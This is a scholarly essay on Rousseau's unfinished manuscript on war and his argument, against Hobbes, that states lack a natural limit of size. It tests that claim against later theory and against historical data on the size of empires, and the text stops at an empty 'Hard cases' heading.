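# Rousseau's argument that states, as artificial bodies without natural limits, make war worse

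## Hobbes, the state of nature and the comparison of states with persons

In the 1750s the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) began a manuscript on war that he never finished. In it he argued that nature limits a person's size and strength, while a state is an *artificial body*, an agent that people make by agreement or design, and can always grow. Its rulers can judge its strength only by comparing it with that of its neighbours, so they cannot feel safe while any neighbour is stronger. Rousseau was writing against Thomas Hobbes, who a century earlier had set the terms of a dispute about whether states, which have no government over them, live as persons would without one.

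### The state of nature

A *state of nature* is the condition of agents who have no common ruler. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described it in *Leviathan* (1651), and later writers have had to accept or dispute his description. He wrote at the end of a civil war and was far more concerned with peace within a country than with peace between countries.

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes begins by arguing that people are roughly equal. Although some are stronger than others, the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by banding together with others who face the same danger. Minds differ even less, he argues, because prudence comes from experience, which everyone can have. Nearly everyone thinks himself wiser than most, and Hobbes takes this as a sign of equality, because people who are content with their share usually have an equal one. He concludes that nobody is so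 superior in strength or mind as to be safe from others.

Hobbes names three causes of quarrel, competition, distrust and the love of glory, and traces them all to this equality. People compete because those of similar ability have similar hopes, and when two of them want something they cannot share, they become enemies. A man who plants a field or builds a good house must expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his liberty or his life, and the robbers then face the same danger from new attackers.

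Distrust, which Hobbes calls *diffidence*, plays a larger part. Someone who cannot rely on his neighbours does best to strike first, by force or trickery, and to go on mastering others until he sees no power left that could endanger him. Some men also enjoy conquest and carry it further than their safety requires. Others would happily stay within modest bounds, but with such men about they cannot survive for long on defence alone. They too must enlarge their power, and Hobbes thinks we ought to allow it. As for glory, each person wants his companions to value him as highly as he values himself, and will fight over a word or a smile.

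Hobbes calls the result war, by which he means a period in which everyone knows that the others are ready to fight, whether or not they are fighting. He compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days. During such a period nobody farms, builds or sails to trade, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds, and life is "solitary, poor, nasty, brutish, and short".

Hobbes thought that fear of death and the wish for a comfortable life incline people to peace, and that reason shows them rules that would leave everyone better off if everyone kept them. But anyone who keeps the rules while others break them becomes easy prey. People therefore need assurance that others will comply, which Hobbes thought only a power strong enough to punish violators could provide. They establish that power either by agreeing among themselves to obey a sovereign or by submitting to a conqueror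 in return for protection. Critics have long asked how people who cannot trust one another could make such an agreement in the first place. In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, the Australian scholar of world politics Hedley Bull (1981) counted this among the classic difficulties of the theory.

### The domestic analogy and Hobbes's exception for kings

Kings and governments have no common ruler over them either. Scholars of world politics call this *anarchy*, and an anarchic world in this sense may be peaceful or violent. The *domestic analogy* is the inference from how persons would live without a government to how states live without a world government. *Reflections on the domestic analogy* (1986) starts from the definition in Bull's *Society and Anarchy in International Relations* (1966). On that definition, the analogy is the argument that persons must stand in awe of a common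 power to live in peace, so states must too, and the world therefore needs a copy of the institutions that keep order within a country.

This inference has two steps. The first goes from the lack of a common ruler to a state of war in Hobbes's sense, a standing readiness to fight. The second goes from the state of war to a misery so great that only a common ruler can end it. Hobbes held that kings live in a state of war, but he denied that this misery follows.

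In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes answers readers who doubt that people ever lived without a common power. He cites the peoples of America, as he imagined them, and the way people used to peaceful government live once civil war breaks out. He also cites kings, who he writes have at all times faced one another like gladiators, with weapons pointed and eyes fixed, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But because kings "uphold thereby the industry of their subjects", he argues, this hostility does not cause the misery that persons suffer without a ruler.

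Hobbes therefore asks for no ruler over kings. Bull points out that the only universal kingdom Hobbes mentions is the Kingdom of God. He explains this by arguing that the sovereigns who create anarchy abroad also make social life possible at home. In Bull's example, in the unlikely event that all states agreed to disarm completely, each would still keep enough force to maintain order within its borders, and that force would at once count in its dealings with the others. Few people would give up order at home to be rid of the danger from other states. Bull finds a further reason in Hobbes's own premises. Persons form states partly to resist attack from outside, and mankind as a whole has no outside enemy.

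Hobbes's exception covers less than it seems to. Garrisons protect the harvest while war remains a posture, but in chapter 13 Hobbes does not discuss what happens to industry once fighting begins. Thibault (2006), in *Les relations internationales et la crise de la pensée politique moderne*, takes Hobbes to have thought that wars between sovereigns would stay limited, but notes that Hobbes also allowed that a foreign war could kill a state. The American political theorist Charles Beitz, who examined the domestic analogy in 1979, doubted that Hobbes's claim about industry was true. Even if it were, he added, it would show only that states need an agreement less urgently than persons do. By then nuclear weapons had changed how the exception looked. Hoffmann (1963), in *Rousseau on War and Peace*, observed that the state, praised as the source of order and liberty for its citizens, had also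 turned out to be a source of chaos between nations, and so of physical danger to those citizens.

### How states differ from persons

Hobbes's exception rests on what kings do for their subjects. Other critics of the domestic analogy have looked at what kind of thing a state is. Hobbes himself opened *Leviathan* with the idea that human art can make an "artificial animal", and his main example is the state. As an artificial animal, a state need not have the weaknesses of natural ones.

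The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza was an early critic of this kind. In his *Political Treatise*, left unfinished at his death in 1677, he wrote that two states stand towards each other as two men do in the state of nature, with one exception. A man cannot secure himself against oppression by another, because sleep overcomes him every day, illness of body or mind often, and old age in the end. A state can secure itself against all of these. For Spinoza, a man in the state of nature is independent only as long as he can guard against oppression. Since one man cannot guard against everybody, his natural right exists more in opinion than in fact. A state can be independent in fact, because its sentries can take turns keeping watch.

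Spinoza nonetheless goes on to call states natural enemies. He holds that one state's will is enough to start a war, while peace requires the will of two, and he allows any state to break a treaty once the hope or fear that led to it has gone. His exception supports the claim that a state can last in such surroundings, but not the stronger claim that it is safe there.

Bull took up Spinoza's point and added to it, as he had already done in *The Anarchical Society* (1977). A single blow can kill a person, but war between states is different. Bull cited the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that war is always a succession of blows, each of which leaves time to think again, and that even a defeat may prove temporary. In Hobbes's reasoning, the fear of death drives persons to accept a ruler, so a state that can lose, recover and fight again has a weaker motive to give up its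 freedom.

Hobbes's persons are also equally vulnerable, whereas states are not. Great powers have less to fear than small ones, and islands have at times had less to fear than states with land frontiers. Between the world wars people likened Canada to a fireproof house, a description that would not have fit Belgium. Bull regarded this inequality as a basic condition of the order that has developed among states. But it leaves a weak state beside a strong one worse off than Hobbes's persons, among whom even the weakest can kill the strongest, because the weak state may have no way to destroy its neighbour.

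Bull himself acknowledged that a nuclear attack could be the single blow that Clausewitz ruled out, and that it could destroy a whole people along with their state. If every state had such weapons, the weakest could again kill the strongest, and Hobbes's equality would return. Bull replied in 1981 that the spread of nuclear weapons had so far left the inequalities between states in place. He added that fear of destruction had not moved governments towards a world government, and that many people took this fear as a new guarantee of peace. His reply describes how governments had behaved over some thirty-five years, but it does not show that they were right to find the danger tolerable.

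Both of Bull's differences concern how easily a state can be destroyed. Beitz asked a wider question because he was answering a different opponent, the sceptic who infers from the state of nature that states owe one another nothing. He argued that Hobbes's conclusion would carry over from persons to states only if four conditions held, and he found that none of them held in the 1970s.

1. States would have to be the only actors. Hobbes's persons have no lasting groups around them that could calm a quarrel. States are made up of people, and companies, officials and associations with interests on both sides of a border press their governments to cooperate, though sometimes they make matters worse.
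2. States would have to be roughly equal in power. Beitz denied that nuclear weapons made them so, because many states would never have them and those that did would differ in their ability to strike back.
3. Each state would have to be able to run its internal affairs independently of the others. In fact employment and prices in one country depend on policy in others, and a government that resorts to force may wreck the trade and finance on which its own plans rest.
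4. Without a superior power to enforce the rules, no state could reasonably expect the others to keep them. Yet governments do keep a great many, from postal agreements to the conventions of diplomacy, and they can answer breaches with censure, embargo or exclusion.

Beitz's list counts against the step that Spinoza and Bull had largely left unchallenged, from the lack of a ruler to a general state of war. He did not think that war was over, and he placed international relations somewhere between a state of nature and a domestic society. He also thought that strong states, which can take some risks safely, may have a duty to improve the rules. But his best evidence comes from fields such as trade, money and health, where no government can get what it wants unless others cooperate. Security is a harder case, because one state can sometimes make itself safer at another's expense, and a habit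 of honouring treaties on matters such as post does little to protect a state from attack.

The three critics disagree about how dangerous relations between states are, but they agree that a state can bear anarchy better than a person could. A state does not sleep or grow old, seldom dies from a single blow, and can find reasons to keep rules that nobody enforces. On this view, one can accept everything Hobbes wrote about persons and still see no need for a ruler over states.

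Like Hobbes, Rousseau held that states differ from persons, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that states fare worse without a common ruler than persons do.

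## Rousseau's argument and the manuscript it comes from

Rousseau gave his reasons in a few pages of a draft he never published. Its editors have disagreed about its date and the order of its pages, so anyone who wants to test those reasons has to know what sort of text it is.

### The manuscript

While working as secretary at the French embassy in Venice in 1743 and 1744, Rousseau conceived a large book called *Political Institutions*. According to Becker's *Apresentação dos Princípios do Direito da Guerra e dos Fragmentos* (2011), the second part would have dealt with the law of nations, trade, and the right of war and conquest. In March 1758 Rousseau told his publisher, Marc-Michel Rey, that his "Principles of the Right of War" were not ready. A year later he gave up the project. The part he kept became *The Social Contract* (1762), and on its last page he called the external relations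 of states a subject too vast for his short sight.

The pages on war came into print piecemeal. Edmond Dreyfus-Brisac published those in the library of Neuchâtel in 1896, in an appendix to an edition of *The Social Contract*. The English scholar C. E. Vaughan reread the manuscript and printed them again in 1915, in French. According to *Los Principios del derecho de la guerra* (2015), the introduction to a Spanish translation, editors kept using Vaughan's order for decades despite obvious gaps in the argument. Vaughan's 1917 English translation of Rousseau, *A Lasting Peace through the Federation of Europe*, includes an essay called *The State of War*, but without the pages that compare persons with states. Writing in the third year of the First World War, Vaughan explained in a footnote that the rest of the essay concerned theories about the origin of society, which had "no bearing upon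 the problems of the present moment". The omitted pages contain Rousseau's explanation of why states cannot leave one another alone.

In 1967 Bernard Gagnebin, one of the editors of Rousseau's collected works, published a further sheet found in Geneva. Grace Roosevelt combined it with the Neuchâtel pages in an English translation of 1987, but she relied on the printed texts. Bruno Bernardi and Gabriella Silvestrini worked from the manuscript itself, and in 2005 they published a reordered text as *Principles of the Right of War*. Bloch (2010), in *Möglichkeit und Unmöglichkeit internationaler Politik*, describes their method. The paper, the ink and the small, careful handwriting are the same throughout. Rousseau had folded each sheet to make four pages, so the three sheets in Neuchâtel and the one in Geneva would make a booklet of sixteen. The folds and the crowding of the writing suggested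 which sheets had lain at the top and bottom of the pile. Becker adds that the order was settled by a Neuchâtel page that breaks off in the middle of a sentence, which the first words on the Geneva sheet complete.

In Vaughan's edition, the argument about states breaks off, and after a gap Rousseau refers to "these examples" when he has given none. In the new order, the Geneva sheet fills that gap. On it, Rousseau treats as already proved that a general relation among states tends to their mutual destruction. He then asks what the life of a state consists in and gives examples of how states injure one another. The comparison of persons with states is therefore his full case for this destructive relation, as far as the manuscript goes.

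Rueff, in *Rousseau, la guerre et les « insinuations pacifiques »*, calls the manuscript a rough draft of a book and declines to decide what its unfinished state means. Bloch thinks it was nearly ready for print, because Rousseau corrected it several times and marked some passages as he marked finished ones. Both can be right, since Rousseau polished the text but did not publish it.

Vaughan dated the text between 1753 and 1755, and the editor of the standard French edition of 1964 dated it between 1756 and 1758. Bernardi and Silvestrini dated it to 1755–56, before Rousseau edited the abbé de Saint-Pierre's peace plan, partly because the Geneva sheet contains the concept of the general will, the common will of a people as a single body, which Rousseau took up in 1755. In *Guerra, diritto e politica*, Silvestrini infers that the first draft of *The Social Contract* also dates from these years.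 If so, Rousseau was working out how a crowd of people can become one body while also asking how such bodies would treat each other.

### The ten steps

Before he turns to states, Rousseau attacks Hobbes's account of human nature. He argues that people are naturally timid and lazy. They want food and sleep, they run from danger, and they become soldiers only after they become citizens. One may kill another in a quarrel, but the quarrel is over within a day.

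If persons without a ruler live in peace, the lack of a ruler cannot by itself explain why states fight each other. Ribeiro (2019), in *O problema das relações interestatais no pensamento político de Rousseau*, notes that Rousseau's conclusion requires him to deny that any natural law effectively binds states, but that this denial is not enough, because he thinks no such law binds persons in the state of nature either. The rest of the explanation has to come from a difference between the nature of a person and the nature of a state.

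Rousseau sets out that difference in consecutive pages under the heading "Of the social state". The numbering below is not his, and he sometimes states a conclusion before a premise it depends on.

1. Once one society exists, others have to form. People who live near it must join it or unite to resist it, and if they do not imitate it, it will swallow them. Rousseau calls this a necessary consequence, but it rests on a claim of fact, that an organised group can overpower people who live scattered. It also assumes that they cannot simply move away.

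2. People who enter a society give up their independence, and Rousseau writes that this independence takes refuge in the societies themselves. That much is nearly a matter of definition. If to be independent is to have no ruler, and persons accept rulers while societies accept none, then only the societies are still independent. He adds a claim of fact in the language of mechanics: these great bodies collide with a more terrible shock than persons do, in proportion to their greater mass. This concerns the damage that a collision does, and leaves open how often collisions happen.

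3. Rousseau now raises an objection to his own view. Why should bodies with so firm a footing collide at all? A person has to look outside himself for food, but a state has what it needs within its borders. Trade need not cause quarrels either, since people in every country lived before there was any trade. Rousseau grants that a state can, strictly speaking, preserve itself from its own resources. He could answer from history, he writes, and fear no reply, but events have a thousand particular causes and he wants to reason from the nature of things. His answer is that states nevertheless have much closer relations with each other than persons do. The concession rules out an easy explanation of war. On Rousseau's account states would fight even if every one of them had enough to eat.

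4. Persons have a *natural measure*, a limit of size, strength and need that nature fixes for their kind. A man can live without the help of others, and the earth yields more than its inhabitants need. His life is short, and "his stomach does not grow with his riches". This is a claim of fact, and hard to dispute so long as it concerns what a person can use or enjoy. It does not cover what a person may want. Rousseau himself writes, in his attack on Hobbes, that in society having more than enough awakens greed, and that whoever has much wants everything. A rich man may therefore go on wanting more, though he can do less and less with it.

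5. A state, "being an artificial body, has no fixed measure", and it can always grow. That it is artificial is a matter of definition. Rousseau explains elsewhere in the manuscript that if one took away the agreement that makes a state, the state would be gone, although nothing in the people and land that composed it had changed. It follows that no size belongs to states by nature, as a size belongs to men. It does not follow that a state can always grow, because a thing without a natural size may still run into limits of other kinds, and Rousseau himself writes a little later that large states sink under their own weight. The claim that growth has no end is a claim of fact and needs evidence.

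6. The size of a state is purely relative, so it has to compare itself with others in order to know itself. Even if it tried to keep to itself, neither gaining nor losing anything, it would become weak or strong as its neighbour grew or shrank. (In the reordered text that Becker translates, it must compare itself "without cease"; Vaughan had put those two words in a footnote, as a discarded variant.) Rousseau introduces this step with a "thus", as though it followed from the lack of a fixed measure. It does not quite follow. A country has so many people and so much grain whatever its neighbours do. Its strength in a fight does depend on theirs, and if Rousseau means strength, the step is true almost by definition. But he also writes that a state feels weak as long as any other is stronger. A state has no feelings apart from those of its people, so this is a claim of fact about rulers and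 citizens, and a bold one.

7. The state's safety therefore requires it to become more powerful than all its neighbours, and it can increase its strength only at their expense. It is always looking for new members to make it harder to shake. This is the main inference of the argument, and it needs a premise that Rousseau leaves unstated, that a stronger neighbour is a danger. It is also unclear whether "all its neighbours" means each of them separately or all of them together. A state that is merely stronger than each of them could still lose to an alliance. The phrase "at their expense" is correct for relative power and wrong for wealth. Suppose two states each have a strength of 100, so that each has half of the total. If both grow to 120, each still has half, and neither can raise its share unless the other's share falls. Yet both now have more than they had before. On Rousseau's premises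 this growth would make neither of them feel safer. Nor can every state do what he says safety requires, since at most one can be stronger than all the rest.

8. Nature limits the inequality between persons, but inequality between societies can grow "until a single one absorbs all the others". This is *absorption*, the end point of the process. The step is a claim about what is possible, and Rousseau writes that inequality *can* grow so far, not that it must. The part about persons comes close to Hobbes's premise of rough equality. Rousseau leaves no room for the settled inequality on which Bull thought the order among states depended, because a state that is behind has reason to catch up and a state that is ahead can pull further away.

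9. The very solidity of a state makes its relations more constant, its actions more certain in their effect and its quarrels more dangerous. Rousseau had first written that its quarrels were harder to end. This is an inference from his view that war is a lasting condition and presupposes lasting relations. Persons in the state of nature drift apart, and their interests change from day to day. States stay where they are, beside the same neighbours, for generations. Spinoza and Bull counted endurance among the advantages of a state. Rousseau accepts the fact and counts it as a danger, since a body that endures can also keep up an enmity. Bloch traces this, together with the lack of a largest size, to the artificial character of the state, which allows it to hold its interests steady. But steady relations would prolong an alliance as well as a feud. The step explains why quarrels last once they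 have begun, and gives no reason why they begin.

10. The parts of a state hold together loosely. Citizens may call themselves its members, but each has a separate life of his own, and they do not belong to it as limbs belong to a body. Its nerves are duller and its muscles weaker, and the least accident can break it up. The public force is smaller than the sum of the private forces that make it up, because much is lost in friction. Rousseau concludes that, in proportion, the feeblest man has more strength to preserve himself than the sturdiest state has. To survive at all, a state must make up for its slow movements with lively passions. He is arguing here against the many writers who held that states have no passions and act on reason alone.

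In this last step, Rousseau's factual claim that citizens are loosely joined is plausible. But he infers that states have strong passions from their need for them, and a thing can need something without having it. The inference would be sounder if states without strong passions had disappeared, leaving only the others. Rousseau could have argued this from his remark that people must imitate the first society or be swallowed by it, but he did not do so here. He calls the compensation a law by which nature preserves species despite their inequality, but does not explain it. This step is also in tension with the previous one, because a state that the least accident can dissolve seems an odd example of solidity. Perhaps he meant that a state's position and interests last while its citizens' obedience is always uncertain, but he does not say so in the manuscript.

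Rousseau could drop the last of his ten steps, about nerves and muscles, and still conclude that there is a general relation between states that tends to mutual destruction. He could also drop the account of how states first arose, provided that there are several of them. But his argument needs the premise that a stronger neighbour is a danger, which is the one he defends least. Someone who thought that a small country could live contentedly beside a large one, as many do, would agree with him that strength is relative but still see no reason for the small country to grow.

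Rousseau prefers to argue from the nature of things rather than from events, but such cases still bear on his argument, because whether states can always grow, and whether their rulers feel weak beside any stronger neighbour, are questions about how actual states behave.

### Size, fear and appetite

Rousseau makes three separate claims in these pages, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. The first is that nature sets no upper limit on a state's size. The second is that a state cannot feel safe while any neighbour is stronger. The third, which readers may remember as the whole argument, is that states are insatiable, whether or not they are safe.

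A state alone on a remote island might have no natural limit on its size, but it would have nobody to fear, and its people might be happy with the island as it was. Fear can also exist without unlimited size. Hobbes's persons have bodies of a fixed size, and distrust still drives them to master one another. Rousseau rejects this as an account of natural man and then gives a very similar account of states. Hobbes also gives an example of appetite without fear in his description of people who love conquest.

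Fear and appetite also lead to different conduct. A state that grew only out of fear would stop once it was stronger than all its neighbours, or once something else had made them harmless, while a state that grew out of appetite would keep growing. The two are easy to confuse because a fearful state may never reach its stopping point. When it absorbs a neighbour, its border moves and it has new neighbours to compare itself with. It could go on until it reached the sea or had absorbed every other state, and from outside it would look like a state driven by appetite.

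Most of what Rousseau writes about states in the ten steps supports the claim about fear. He writes that a state tries to outgrow its neighbours for its safety and preservation, that it is always looking for new members because they make it harder to shake, and that its passions substitute for the strength it lacks. Plain greed appears instead in his remarks on persons, where he writes that the madness of universal monarchy never tormented any heart but that of a great king. He attributes this appetite to a ruler who already has too much, and a state may not have such a ruler.

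Bloch instead holds that the state, because it is artificial, is driven solely by what Rousseau called *amour-propre*, a self-regard that depends on comparison with others, as opposed to simple care for one's own preservation. Rousseau's states do have to compare themselves with others to know what they are, which gives the reading some support. But Rousseau does not use the word in the ten steps, and there is more than one reason to compare. Someone driven by amour-propre looks at others to see how they regard him, whereas a government may count its neighbour's regiments only to learn whether it could survive an attack, and so compare out of care for its preservation. Bloch's conclusion needs the further premise that a state also cares about rank for its own sake.

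Other scholars support the narrower reading. Ribeiro quotes the French philosopher Blaise Bachofen, who holds that states are in a state of war, if not actually at war, simply because they exist at the same time. Fear alone would be enough to cause this, even if no state were greedy.

Rousseau's argument relies heavily on fear, but he needs the point about size to explain why the fear never ends. If states had a natural size, as persons do, and stopped growing at roughly the same point, a full-grown state could know that none of its neighbours would ever be much stronger than it was. It might still fear an alliance, as Hobbes's persons do, but it would have no reason to keep growing. In Rousseau's account no state can rule out a much stronger neighbour, because however large it becomes, another may become larger.

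## Whether states have a natural limit of size

This endless fear rests on Rousseau's fourth and fifth steps, which contrast the natural measure of persons with a state's power to keep growing.

### Two meanings of a natural limit

"Natural limit" can mean two things. A *limit of kind* comes from what a thing is. A person stops growing after some twenty years, and more food will not make an adult taller. A *limit of cost* comes from circumstances that make each addition cost more or bring in less than the last, until another is not worth having. An empire may stop at the edge of a desert because a garrison on the far side would cost more than the province there could pay, but that limit moves if its engineers dig wells.

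Because states are artificial, they have no size limit set by the kind of thing they are, but they may still have other limits. A bridge is also artificial, yet every bridge design has a span at which it would collapse under its own weight.

A limit set by cost could even reduce fear between states as much as a natural size would, but only if it lasted long enough for rulers to rely on it and most states came close to it, as most children come close to an adult height. If either condition fails, a state may have a much stronger neighbour even though no state can grow forever, and that would be enough to support most of what Rousseau wants to show.

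### The limits in Rousseau's own pages

Rousseau himself supplied much of the case that growth weakens a state and so limits its size. In the manuscript on war, a page after writing that a state can always grow, he remarks that small states have more vigour for their size than large ones because, he says, public feeling does not increase with territory. As a state expands, he argues, its will cools and its movements weaken, until it sinks under its own weight and wastes away.

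By 1762 Rousseau had turned this remark into an argument. In chapters nine and ten of the second book of *The Social Contract*, he discusses the proper size of a people. He begins by comparing the state to the human body, whereas the manuscript contrasts the two. He writes that nature has set limits to the height of a well-made man, outside which it makes only giants and dwarfs. In the same way, a state at its best is neither too large to be governed well nor too small to maintain itself.

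Most of Rousseau's reasons for limiting the size of states concern large ones. He argues that administration grows harder with distance, as a weight grows heavier at the end of a longer lever. Every city, district, province and viceroyalty has its own officials, who cost more the higher their rank. The people pay for them all, which leaves little for emergencies. One set of laws cannot suit provinces with different customs and climates, but different laws confuse peoples who trade and intermarry. Citizens feel little affection for rulers they never see and countrymen they do not know. Eventually, keeping distant officials obedient uses up all the state's energy, and the state collapses under its own weight.

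Yet in the same chapter Rousseau writes that all peoples have a kind of "centrifugal force", by which they press on one another and tend to grow at their neighbours' expense, like the whirlpools of matter that Descartes used to explain the motions of the planets. Weak peoples risk being swallowed, so a statesman has to find a mean between the reasons for expanding and the reasons for contracting. Rousseau gives priority to the reasons for contracting, because they are internal and absolute, whereas the reasons for expanding are external and relative.

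One can reconcile the two texts by reading the bound as the largest size at which a state can be governed well. States can exceed it, just as giants exist although they are badly made men. The manuscript then describes what states do, while *The Social Contract* advises a lawgiver on what they should do, and a government can ignore that advice. The chapter supports this reading well. Rousseau mentions states whose very constitution obliged them to keep conquering, and he regards this necessity as a sign of their coming fall.

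One sentence in Rousseau conflicts with his argument that states have no natural limit of size. He writes that every body politic has a "maximum strength which it cannot exceed", and which it only loses by growing larger. If so, a state past that maximum weakens itself with each conquest, and its fear gives it a reason to stop. Elsewhere he claims only that small states are stronger in proportion to their size, which is compatible with endless growth. A state with ten times its neighbour's population and half the strength per head is still five times as strong. Most of the reasons he lists, such as more expensive officials and less devoted citizens, support this weaker claim. Only his description of a state that spends all its energy on holding itself together supports a decline in total strength.

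In the tenth chapter, Rousseau also requires less of a safe state than he does in the manuscript. He writes that the people best fitted to receive laws can resist each of its neighbours single-handed, or get help from one of them to repel another. A people that needed only this could stop growing much sooner than one that had to outgrow all its neighbours. He admits that few peoples meet all his conditions.

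### What growth costs

Economists and political scientists have since described the disadvantages of size more exactly. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding named one of them the *loss-of-strength gradient*. A country's military power is greatest at its home base and falls with distance, because soldiers, food and ammunition have to travel. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes the diagram he used to explain this, in which the world's only two countries are points on a line and the strength of each slopes downward from its home.

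Suppose that country A has a strength of 100 at home and country B a strength of 60, and that each loses 10 for every thousand kilometres its army travels. If their capitals are 3,000 kilometres apart, A's army arrives at B's capital with a strength of 70 and can take it. If they are 5,000 kilometres apart, it arrives with 50, and B can hold out. The two armies are then equally strong 4,500 kilometres from A's capital, and a border could settle there.

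Rousseau's sixth step, in which the size of a state is purely relative, therefore ignores where states would fight, which affects how much they have to fear from each other. A large but distant state may be less dangerous than a medium-sized neighbour. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) similarly argues that modern research on whether equal or unequal power leads to more conflict has generally overlooked the gradient.

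Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient, the decline in a state's military power with distance from its base, limits how far the state can reach from that base, but a state can move its bases. Once it holds a province, it can build depots and raise troops there, and its strength then declines from the new frontier instead. The gradient can also become less steep. In 1965 Boulding wrote of "an enormous increase in the range of the deadly projectile", as quoted in the Military Wiki. Defenders of the gradient reply that better transport does not permanently make distance easier to overcome, and that air power has not permanently replaced ground forces stationed nearby. Even if they are right, the gradient makes expansion harder without setting a fixed limit, because its steepness depends on equipment.

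Such costs can produce exclusive territories even if states have no natural size. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends Boulding's idea in a mathematical model and tests it in an experiment. When the experimenters raised the fixed cost of entering a conflict, exclusive territories became more likely, as the model predicted. The result supports the mechanism, but the players were not governments and had no subjects to control.

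Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, weigh the benefits of a large country against the drawbacks of a diverse one. A large country can spread the cost of an army, courts and a currency over many taxpayers. But its people differ more in what they want from a government, and one policy has to serve them all.

A simplified example, which is not their own model, shows how shared costs and discontent together determine a country's best size. Suppose a country has *n* million people. Its army and courts cost 100 units whatever its population, so each million pays 100/*n*. Discontent with unsuitable policies adds a burden of *n* units for each million. The total burden on each million, 100/*n* + *n*, is lowest at 10 million people, where it is 20. At 5 million or 20 million it is 25. If a foreign threat raises the cost of the army and courts to 400, the best size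 doubles to 20 million. A country's best size therefore depends partly on how dangerous its neighbours are, which weakens Rousseau's claim that the reasons for contracting are internal and absolute.

Alesina and Spolaore concluded from their model that democratisation leads to secessions, and that voting tends to produce more countries than is efficient, because a region that leaves can ignore the extra taxes the others must then pay. They also concluded that economic integration increases the number of countries, because a small country that can sell abroad has less need of a large home market.

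These conclusions concern citizens who choose their borders. A review of the two economists' later book, published by the Independent Institute, an American research organisation, distinguishes how big a nation ought to be from how big nations will be. A ruler who does not suffer from his subjects' discontent has little reason to stop at the best size. The Tufts Daily's *Economics of the size of nations* (2005) adds that rulers who care less about what their subjects want may build inefficiently large countries and empires. Spolaore's *The Economics of Political Borders* treats borders set by revenue-seeking rulers and borders set by war as separate cases. Rousseau had states of this sort in mind, and they may grow beyond the size at which they can be governed well.

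The Qing empire in China (1644–1912) kept growing even though it was hard to govern. Moriguchi and Sng (2022) report in *The Size of Polities in Historical Political Economy* that about 20,000 ranked officials governed perhaps 300 million people in 1800, or one for every 15,000. Sixteenth-century England had one royal official for every 4,000. In 1750 Chinese tax revenue per head, measured in silver, was 11 per cent of England's. Two Qing emperors encouraged their subjects to send complaints about corrupt officials straight to the throne, but each soon gave up because there were too many to handle. The same system worked reasonably well in Japan, which was far smaller. Yet the Qing empire grew from 6.5 million square kilometres in 1650 to 14.7 million in 1790, according to the political scientist Rein Taagepera's estimates in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997).

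Low taxes need not be a sign of weakness. Moriguchi and Sng cite Rosenthal and Wong's view that the Chinese state taxed lightly because it had little to fear from outside. But they add that when a need did arise, trying to raise money could bring down a dynasty. The Ming, who ruled before the Qing, raised taxes to meet a threat from Manchuria and set off the rebellions that ended their rule. This fits Rousseau's claim that an overextended state has nothing left for emergencies. It also means that a state may pass its limit long before its rulers discover it.

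### Five thousand years of empires

Testing whether states have a maximum size requires data on their sizes over a long period. Taagepera (1978), in *Size and Duration of Empires*, measured the areas of historical empires, mostly by tracing their outlines in atlases with an instrument called a planimeter, and listed the three largest at intervals from 3000 BC. He expected errors of about 10 per cent. He would have preferred to measure power but could not, and he conceded that area is only an indirect sign of it.

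The size of the largest empires has risen in jumps. Between about 2850 and 700 BC none exceeded 1.3 million square kilometres, the area of a circle with a radius of about 650 kilometres. A mounted messenger without relays covered at most 100 kilometres a day, so Taagepera suggested that central control weakened once a message took more than a week. Then the Medes and Persians built an empire of more than 5 million square kilometres. He attributes this to relay stations and to a system in which the king gave governors power that he could take back. A third rise began after 1600, and European states owed it at first to their lead in technology. The British empire reached about 35 million square kilometres around 1920, roughly a quarter of the world's dry land outside Antarctica. *More People, Fewer States* (2024), a book by Taagepera and Miroslav Nemčok, calls the empires of the three phases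 runner, rider and engineer empires, after their messengers.

Marchetti and Ausubel propose a more precise rule in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*. They fitted S-shaped growth curves to twenty empires and concluded that empires stop expanding about fourteen days' travel from the capital. They explain the fortnight by human biology, arguing that a chief must renew his subjects' submission at least once every lunar month. If so, the limit would come from human nature rather than money, and states would have something like a natural measure. But they call this explanation a daring leap, and they concede that the British and Spanish empires could not keep to the rule and governed distant lands through viceroys. Because the supposed limit is measured in days, faster travel extends it, and they think aircraft have made a global empire possible.

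The measurements count against Rousseau's claim that a state can always grow. For about two thousand years the largest empires did not grow past a certain size, and no ruler of that time could have known that this limit would rise. A limit set by the cost of governing can therefore last far longer than any government's plans. It rises when somebody finds a cheaper way to send orders or supervise officials, and AI could provide one.

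But most states are far below the ceiling. In AD 100, by Taagepera's figures, Han China covered 6.5 million square kilometres, Rome 4.4 million and its eastern rival Parthia 2.3 million, and many peoples held far less. Moriguchi and Sng point out that China today has about 130,000 times as many inhabitants as the Pacific state of Tuvalu, while what may be the world's largest university has only about 2,600 times as many students as the small École normale supérieure in Paris. Alesina and Spolaore's model cannot explain this spread, because all countries in it end up the same size. The natural limits on human growth keep adults similar in height, but the limits on states only cap the largest and do not protect small ones. The state of Qin could not reach most of the world, yet it annexed its last rivals in 221 BC and became the only state in China. Rousseau's conclusion that a state may always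 face a much stronger neighbour therefore still holds, even though his claim about endless growth does not.

The evidence gives less support to Rousseau's claim that large states waste away under their own weight. Taagepera calculated how long 78 large states that had risen and fallen stayed above half their greatest stable size. The median was 130 years, it had not changed over five thousand years, and he saw no sign that it depended on size. But because all 78 states were large, the figure doesn't show whether small states last longer.

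He also observed that empires often set size records by claiming deserts, steppes and tundra where few people lived. Governments have now divided up all such land outside Antarctica, so a state could set a new record only by conquering or merging with another state. Rousseau's claim that a state can grow only at its neighbours' expense is therefore closer to the truth for territory now than it was in his day.

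A single world state, the end point that Rousseau called absorption, looks remote on these figures. In *How Top States Have Become Larger*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) find that if the largest empire's area kept growing on its past trend, it would cover the world around the year 4400. They stress that a projection is not a prediction, and the trend could fail, as the ceiling of 700 BC did.

### Hard cases

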